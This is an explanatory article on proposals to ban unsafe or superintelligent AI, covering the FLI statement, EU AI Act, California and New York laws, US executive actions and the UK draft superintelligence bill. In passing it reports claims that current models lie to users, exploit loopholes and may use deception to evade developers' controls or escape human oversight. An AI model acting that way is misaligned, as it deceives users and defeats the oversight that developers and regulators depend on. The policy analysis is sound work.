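# Banning unsafe AI while permitting safe advanced AI: the proposals and the problem of drawing the line

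## What would it mean to ban unsafe AI and permit safe AI?

Proposals to ban unsafe artificial intelligence (AI) and permit safe AI would forbid companies from building or releasing systems that could escape human control or cause mass harm, while allowing other AI. Some supporters want to allow even AI as capable as a person, if it is safe. Such a law has to state in advance which systems it bans, and most disputes in the field are ultimately about how it could do so.

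The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, organised the appeal, which a group of scientists and public figures made on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's own account, by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton beside the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice,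 a papal adviser on AI and Prince Harry. The appeal has gathered more than 71,000 signatures. By September 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom had bills to ban superintelligent AI, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

### How developers build and test a model

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes the pre-training stage. Developers show the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

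Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into this work, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or four million billion billion operations, to train.

Fine-tuning follows pre-training and costs much less. Developers train the model further on narrower material, such as a large set of X-ray images, or reward it for answers that people prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from this later stage and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them. Developers can also train a cheap model on the outputs of a strong one. In one case this reportedly cost about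 $10,000, not counting the cheap model's pre-training. An inspector who looked only at pre-training would therefore miss part of what makes a model capable.

Developers and outside testers run capability evaluations to find out what a model can do, such as whether it can find flaws in software or guide a novice through making a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models could help novices make such weapons. The same survey describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can also miss one.

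### AGI, superintelligence and the quarrel over "safe"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs at about human level across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of them. Neither term has an agreed legal meaning, and proposed definitions classify the same system differently.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), one detailed attempt, defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". The researchers took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, weighted them equally, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The researchers warned that a total score can hide such a gap, since a system that scored 90% but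 had no lasting memory would still be badly impaired.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it cannot define generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the psychological definition leaves open whether a performance counts if the system gives it only when prompted, a gap that a court would notice. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered a commercial test, under which AI becomes AGI once it can generate $100 billion in profit.

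The wording of the October 2025 appeal has the same problem. Its official page defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive ...", while Hardin describes it as AI capable of "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed everyone at mathematics, law and programming but could not remember the previous week might meet Hardin's definition but not the official one.

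AI can also be dangerous without being general. Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can attack power grids. A law that banned only AGI or superintelligence would not cover either.

Signatories of the Statement disagree about whether superintelligence could ever be safe. The actor Stephen Fry said that it would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control", which makes "safe superintelligence" a contradiction. Bengio treated safety as a research goal, speaking of what it would take to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, base their case on how little is currently understood about AI. They argue that nobody can read a model's aims from its weights,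 and that current models already lie to users and exploit loopholes despite their developers' best efforts.

People disagree about the phrase "safe AGI" along similar lines, with the complication that an AGI harmless in itself might still be able to do AI research. Scher and colleagues think such a system could help produce superintelligence within months or a few years, so their draft treaty would stop development before anyone built one. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is much less worried. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate moderated by Liron Shapira, Ball predicted that by roughly 2030 a system would outdo every human at coding and legal reasoning, and speed up AI research, without posing the risks that worry the signatories.

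### Permanent ban, conditional ban, pause and licence

In public debate, people often conflate four policies that differ in what would happen if years passed and nobody learned anything new about safety.

A permanent ban would stay in force even if somebody found a way to make the technology safe, unless the legislature repealed it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are promoting a bill in the US Congress that would permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

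A conditional ban also stays in force, but it can be lifted once its conditions are met. The Statement on Superintelligence proposes a ban of this kind, as does the treaty by Scher and colleagues, who expect that the halt could last for decades. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a fair reading of the text, but if nobody can meet the conditions, the ban is permanent in practice.

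A pause ends on a set date, regardless of what anyone has learned by then. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they did not stop. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that opponents have since used that letter to mock anyone who raises the danger of advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause. There was similar confusion about the 2025 statement against building superintelligence for now. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called it a "Stop AI" letter, while Mowshowitz, who signed it, understood it to leave ordinary AI development alone.

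Under a licence, a developer may apply at any time, and a refusal applies only to the system in question. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute and the most prominent advocate of banning superintelligence, defended this policy when Shapira asked how a statute could define superintelligence. Tegmark said it did not need to. Companies would instead have to demonstrate to independent experts that a powerful system would stay under control and would not teach terrorists to make weapons, much as drug makers must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime, not a ban, and Tegmark did not object. A ban and a licence can have the same effect on a system that nobody can show to be safe, but a licence also covers systems far below superintelligence and requires a permanent regulator.

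Ball doubted that the models of drug and aircraft regulation would work for AI. He said an aviation regulator checks positive facts about parts, such as the composition of a turbine blade, and never asks for proof that a plane will not crash. It is unclear what the equivalent facts would be for a system that can do almost anything. Ball also expected threatened industries to press an AI regulator to block AI that merely eliminated jobs.

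Actual proposals mix these forms. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the Sanders–Casar bill combines its permanent ban with a "pause" on advanced AI until federal safeguards are in place. The pause has no end date, so it is a conditional ban. Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed legislation that would slow development without stopping it, but safety experts objected that dangerous progress would continue.

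### Who would declare a scientific consensus?

The Statement does not specify how to determine whether its first condition is met, including who counts as a scientist, how much dissent a consensus allows, and who announces that one exists. Scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence *will be* built safely. This requires predicting how companies and states will behave as well as assessing the methods. A reliable technique would not be enough if some developers were likely to skip it.

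Two existing bodies come close to what the condition needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. But the report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy noted in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, and Bengio, who led the work, also signed the Statement, which opponents of a ban would point out. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites its preliminary report of 1 July 2026. A statute or treaty could give either body the power to declare the condition met. Its members would then be deciding whether an industry may proceed, so governments would care much more about who was appointed.

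Ball's main objection is that banning superintelligence "until proven safe" would obstruct the research needed to prove it safe. He argued that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe by speculation; they have to build at least large parts of it and study them in confinement. In his view, a ban would either prevent that research or reserve it for one approved group, which would then hold a dangerous monopoly. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball said he would not have protested a call never to build superintelligence, because he objected only to the "until proven safe" condition. One reply was that societies already ban technologies they deem unsafe without giving anyone central power. Mowshowitz thinks that proof is the wrong standard and that the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Ball's objection loses force if experiments on less capable,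 lawful systems reveal how stronger ones would behave, but nobody has established that they do.

The second condition, public buy-in, is no easier to measure, because somebody has to choose what question to ask the public. In the institute's own US poll, 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark claimed, based on the 5% figure, that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, since a person can want more rules, or have no opinion, without opposing the race.

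### Acting before harm or after it

Prohibitions and licences apply before anything has gone wrong, whereas liability lets a company release its product and lets the people it injures sue afterwards. Ball defended liability as the ordinary American path, in which people use a technology, courts deal with the harms that come to light, and standards develop from that experience. He said that rules written before that experience tend to be unrealistic and burdensome.

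Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded the point and added that if someone used a company's model to start a pandemic that cost $100 trillion, the lawsuits would bankrupt the company without fully compensating the victims. Rare but enormous harms are a standard argument for setting rules in advance. But Ball wanted to place those rules elsewhere, for example by requiring firms that synthesise DNA to screen their orders for pathogens. Screening may work against a terrorist who needs a laboratory, but it does less to stop an AI system that acts against its operators.

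Tegmark was willing to leave most AI, such as protein-folding software and self-driving cars, to liability and trial and error. The two men therefore disagree less about principle than about where the exceptional cases begin and how soon they will arrive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting difficulty the "evidence dilemma", because early rules may be useless or harmful, but conclusive evidence may come too late.

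### Why a law needs a proxy

A rule that applies before any harm has happened must rely on a proxy, something that an official can check today and that tends to accompany the danger. A speed limit, for example, is a proxy for dangerous driving. It forbids a careful driver from going fast on an empty road and allows a careless one to drive just under the limit.

Every proxy for unsafe AI forbids some systems that would have been safe and allows some that are not. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues risks both errors. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, although they acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. DeepSeek-R1, which people have used openly since early 2025, exceeds that limit, so a new model trained with as much compute would be illegal even if it were harmless. Meanwhile, better algorithms keep increasing what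 developers can get out of a run just under the limit, so a permitted run could produce an unsafe model.

Lowering the limit would permit fewer unsafe systems but ban more safe ones, and raising it would do the reverse. Only a proxy that tracks the danger more closely can reduce both mistakes. The best limit for an imperfect proxy depends on which mistake is worse. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit because they believe that permitting even one unsafe system could lead to extinction. Ball fears that a statutory definition of superintelligence would also cover systems that could advance many sciences at once.

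People can also disagree about whether an error has occurred. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the US bill would outlaw. Banning today's systems would be wrongful only if they are safe, and a supporter of the bill may well deny that they are.

Legislators and researchers have proposed five ways to draw the line. A law can ban AI that could cause certain harms, such as escaping human control or killing large numbers of people. It can list abilities that no system may have. It can cap the computing power used in training. It can permit only certain designs, such as systems that answer questions but cannot act on their own. Or it can require a regulator to approve each case, and the regulator then has to know how much risk is acceptable.

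## What does AI law already prohibit?

As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States bans building superintelligence or limits how capable AI may be. The EU bans ten AI practices, and since August it has also had the power to remove a dangerous model from its market. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, and New York will soon do the same. The US federal government has no statute on the subject, but in June it got Anthropic to take two new models offline.

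### The EU's ten banned practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes it illegal to sell, deploy or use AI systems for:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in the same way;
- "social scoring", which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated settings or out of proportion to what they did;
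- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- building face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation;
- identifying people live in public places for law enforcement, with some exceptions;
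- making sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent;
- making child sexual abuse material.

The bans on sexual images and abuse material are new this month. The other eight have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The regulator also says that officials must assess each case on its own facts. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

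The ban on manipulation shows how narrowly these provisions are worded. It covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour, so a company can break it without meaning to. But the technique must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A chatbot that flattered a customer into buying an overpriced phone case would probably be legal, but one that persuaded a lonely pensioner to hand over their life savings probably would not. The Act's preamble also exempts lawful psychological treatment and ordinary advertising.

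Other bans have exceptions in the article itself. Police may identify people in public in real time where it is "strictly necessary" for purposes such as finding an abducted child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. They normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first. A legal study, *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), distinguishes absolute prohibitions from relative ones and considers the article as a whole limited in what it restricts.

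### The ban on "nudification" apps

"Nudification" apps turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The EU banned them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. The regulation's new prohibitions began to apply on 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The regulation also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, as ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) reported.

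Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, called this an "outright ban" in the Parliament's *AI Act* press release, but the terms negotiators agreed in May are more complicated. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), they ban selling or deploying a system whose purpose is to make such images. They also ban selling a system without reasonable safety measures to stop people making such images with it.

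The rule on safety measures is unusual for Article 5 because a company can make a general image generator lawful by adding reasonable safeguards, and can break the law by leaving them out, even if most customers use it for harmless purposes. *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online guide to the Act, describes the article as offering no compliance route, meaning that no assessment, paperwork or consent can make a banned practice lawful. That is true of social scoring but not of image generators. Under this rule, a product's legality depends on what it can do and how well its maker has restrained it, which is much closer to what supporters of a conditional ban on superintelligence want. But image generators are a far easier case than superintelligence, because everyone can recognise the forbidden output, a tester can try to produce it in an afternoon, and a filter that fails once does not cause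 a catastrophe.

### Banning a use and banning a system

Apart from that rule, Article 5 mostly forbids uses. Formally it applies to "AI systems", but it identifies them by how people use them. For example, face-recognition software that police may not use on a crowd can legally be used to unlock a phone. The proposals on superintelligence would instead forbid a system because of its abilities, even if its owner kept it in a locked laboratory and used it only to design cancer drugs.

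A ban on uses appeals to people who want to keep safe AI legal, because it leaves the technology available for everything else. Officials can also enforce it by establishing who ran the system, on whom, and with what result. If the ban is on the system itself, they have no such events to examine, so they need a proxy for whether the system is unsafe.

A ban on uses works by deterring users. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and acted against them, nobody would have chosen the forbidden use. To prevent an escape, the law has to apply earlier, to the people who build and release the system.

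A company could train a superintelligence in Paris without breaking any of the ten prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market, as well as AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes.

### What the EU requires of the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to damage public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and the Commission can also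 designate models as having systemic risk.

Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act does not itself state what a developer must do if the risk remains too high.

The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, commits companies that sign it to examining four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must write down beforehand how much of each risk they will accept, and may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and reassess the model, and where necessary withhold it, restrict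 access or recall it.

This comes close to a conditional ban, and it covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own standard of acceptable risk and decides whether it has met that standard, subject to review by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that has not signed must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means.

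Under Article 93, the Commission may itself request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can first examine the model, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists, and try to negotiate a solution. A developer who ignores the request can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for using AI to read employees' emotions is more than twice as large.

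Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the AI Office started enforcement on 2 August 2026. The power to withdraw models took effect the same day. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

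So the EU can already ban a model from the market because of the danger it poses, without showing that anyone has misused it, but the Commission has to act against one model at a time. Developers do not need approval before release, so the Commission may reach a dangerous model only after millions of people have started using it. If the developer has published the weights, a recall cannot retrieve the copies that others have downloaded. A model that a company keeps for its own research may not count as being on the market, yet many people expect the most dangerous systems to be those that companies use internally to speed up AI research.

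### California's vetoed release ban

California came close to directly banning the release of dangerous models. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering the most expensive models. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would "cause or materially enable a critical harm".

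The critical harms listed in the bill included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and comparable destruction by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime. Before training a model, developers would also have needed a way to shut it down completely.

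Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that singling out large models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even basic functions performed by a large model, regardless of whether the system was "deployed in high-risk environments".

Newsom was in effect arguing for regulating uses. The argument is convincing for a model that helps a bank refuse loans, since the same model does no harm in a crossword app. It is weaker for the harms that SB 1047 listed, because a model that can teach a novice to make a nerve agent is dangerous in whatever app a company puts it in. The complaint about small models is harder to answer, because it applies to any law that selects models by their size or cost.

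### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do about it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

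California's SB 53 does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model. A developer that honestly disclosed a serious risk and followed its own framework could release the model without breaking this law. But the developer must follow that framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's framework promises to withhold any model that crosses a certain threshold, the company breaks the law by releasing one. It can change the promise, though, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

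New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, almost the same test as in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only with amendments, which removed the ban and replaced much of the text with language from SB 53. The amended act, which applies from January 2027, requires developers to publish frameworks like those required in California, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and creates an office to oversee them.

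The two states define their central terms in nearly the same way. Catastrophic risk means death, serious injury or property damage on a large scale from a "single incident", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a draft federal bill. Most kinds of event count as critical safety incidents only if someone has been hurt or has lost property. An exception is a model's use of deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls, which counts even if it has caused no harm. The laws require the developer to report such an event, but not to withdraw the model.

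Illinois has since passed a similar law. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), describes all three as resting on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey thinks this is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also finds signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. That consensus is about disclosure and does not extend to which models nobody may release. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, could override all three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

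### Federal approval without a licensing law

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

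Within two weeks the government went much further. It issued a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had just unveiled, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. O'Brien (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the Commerce Department had "effectively banned" Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model. On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that officials had asked to approve access customer by customer. OpenAI complied but said that this should not become the normal arrangement.

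The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework but disclosed neither the document nor the tests (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, says that the proposed MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That is a fair description of what happened in June, when two leading companies let the government decide who could use their models. But a licensing law would also give developers a published standard to meet and a decision they could challenge in court,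 neither of which they have now, and it would give the public some way of knowing what officials had checked. The executive order's tests concern cyberattacks, so a model could pass them and still escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon.

The administration has dealt with wider safety questions by agreement with AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the commitment as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

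The White House published the resulting dates in a statement on X, reproduced in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

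The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) points out that the companies and the government also haven't fully defined the "critical areas" that the internal controls are supposed to monitor. Because the agreement is voluntary, a company could release a model its auditor judged unsafe without breaking a legally enforceable promise.

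## Can a law define banned AI by the harm it could do?

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence, which it defines by the damage a system could do to national security. Alex Sobel, a backbench MP from the governing Labour party, introduced it on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI says on its *UK ASI Draft Bill* page that it wrote the bill with support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg. One of the US bill's two definitions uses a similar test, covering AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

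Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A bill at this stage has a title and a summary but may have no full text, according to the tracking site Parallel Parliament. The detail is in ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which has 42 sections. The reported differences between the draft and the introduced bill are trivial. Stan gives the title without the word "Security", and *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm publication Out-Law, quotes the definition with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities". Out-Law's description otherwise matches the draft.

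### What section 3 bans

Section 3 of the draft defines superintelligence as any AI system that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities in their work, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

The definition does not mention intelligence or human-level performance. A system that outperformed every living mathematician would be legal if it could not threaten the state. But a cyberweapon that could cripple the army's communications might be illegal even if it could do nothing else. A court would not have to decide what general intelligence is, but it would have to decide whether a machine could defeat the security services, which may be no easier.

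An earlier proposal from Sobel and ControlAI was narrower. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system had to be capable of all three and act autonomously. Section 3 requires neither, so it could also cover a system that caused harm on a person's orders.

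Section 3 applies to a system based on what it can do, regardless of how it tends to behave. A superintelligence that could overpower the police but reliably didn't would still be illegal. The draft doesn't exempt developers who prove that a system is under control, and it gives no regulator the power to exempt them. It also binds the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence could not build such a system either. Sobel's justification for this permanent ban, as Out-Law reported, is that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control".

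The wording leaves at least two questions open. The first is whether a court should assess a model with its safeguards or without them. A company could argue that its model cannot damage national security because it runs in a sealed data centre behind several filters. The second is whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities, as a defence lawyer would argue, or only one.

### Precursor resources, skills and accelerants

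The draft would also regulate three kinds of precursor, so that officials can act before anyone has built a superintelligence.

Precursor resources are measurable inputs that developers need. The Home Secretary must list computing power as one and may add others. The draft does not limit how much computing power anyone may use. Officials would monitor its use by designating large suppliers. These suppliers must record who their customers are, how much computing power each one gets and, as far as the supplier knows, what each one uses it for. Any supplier must report a customer it suspects of an offence.

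Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The Home Secretary must list four:

- breaking into computer systems without authorisation;
- manipulating people into actions that cause serious harm;
- obtaining enough money or credit to acquire infrastructure, services or staff;
- designing or procuring high-risk technology, including biological weapons and vehicles or robots capable of causing physical harm.

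A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", without meaningful human direction of the important steps. A person who only hands over a password or follows the system's instructions does not count as directing it.

The Home Secretary must then prescribe precautions for developers to avoid "material improvements" in these skills. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase in what the system can do. The precautions must include filtering dangerous material out of the training data and making sure training does not reward the dangerous behaviour. Developers would also have to identify harmless abilities that could carry over into a precursor skill.

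Precursor accelerants are research aims that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The Home Secretary must list automated AI research as one, meaning research in which AI carries out a substantial part of AI research and development with little human direction. The draft bans working towards this aim outright, even if the work produces nothing dangerous. An AI system may still help with research if a person specifies or approves its objectives and methods before each important stage.

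None of these categories would have legal force until the Home Secretary made the regulations, so much of the line between banned and permitted AI is still undefined.

### How someone would commit the main offence

Section 7 makes it an offence to develop superintelligence, or to facilitate its development, either intentionally or recklessly.

The intentional version of the offence covers activities "designed to" develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. Under section 7, these include any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill. Pursuing an accelerant also counts. A company that deliberately trained a model to break into networks would therefore commit the offence even if it had no interest in superintelligence and its model was far from superintelligent.

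Section 7 also rules out three defences to the intentional offence: that the work was meant to bring benefits of any kind, that the accused followed a voluntary safety code, and that the work was a sideline to research with another purpose.

For the reckless version, prosecutors must establish a substantial risk that the accused's activities could develop or facilitate superintelligence. They must also establish that the accused either failed to give that risk due consideration or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

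The draft makes both substantial risk and recklessness easier to establish. If the activities led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court presumes a substantial risk. The draft does not specify whether the accused can rebut this presumption. If the accused also broke the rules on precautions, and the breach is materially connected with the risk, that is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. The court must also consider any extra precautions, how foreseeable the risk was, and whether the accused ignored warnings or test results. However, it must count only precautions meant to prevent a superintelligence and disregard those meant to manage one safely once it exists.

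An individual who commits the main offence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus a daily fine if the offence continues. The court must order that the model, its training data and the hardware be forfeited and, normally, destroyed. The same penalties apply to deploying or operating a superintelligence, and to pursuing an accelerant.

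Employees can be liable too. Anyone partly responsible for a company's offence is treated as having committed it, unless they can show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer who suspected that a project was illegal and kept working on it would have no defence under this section.

### A coding model that gets better at hacking

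Suppose a company trains a new model to write cleaner code with fewer bugs. Its previous model could, unaided, carry out network break-ins that would take a skilled person an hour. When the company tests the new model, it finds that the model can carry out break-ins that would take five hours.

This result would be in line with the recent rate of improvement in frontier models. The day before Sobel introduced the bill, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the government's AI Security Institute had found that the length of cyber tasks these models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or a little over fivefold in a year (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Most recent models were well ahead of that trend.

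The new model is almost certainly not a superintelligence under section 3, because a five-hour break-in does not put the army out of action. The company can therefore use and sell it without committing the offence of deploying or operating a superintelligence.

The company is probably not guilty of the intentional offence either, because it designed the training to improve coding. Prosecutors would search the training records for evidence of another purpose. If engineers had rewarded the model for breaking into practice networks, the company would be at serious risk of conviction, even if they had done so to help hospitals find their own security weaknesses.

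The company's main legal risk is a finding of recklessness. An expert witness would compare the two models' test results and very likely call a fivefold increase meaningful. The court would then presume a substantial risk, and the outcome would depend on how the company had behaved. If it had left a large collection of working attack code in the training data, in violation of the regulations, prosecutors would have most of what they needed to prove recklessness. Emails showing that a tester had warned that the model was getting good at hacking, and that a manager had told the team to carry on, would be even worse for the company.

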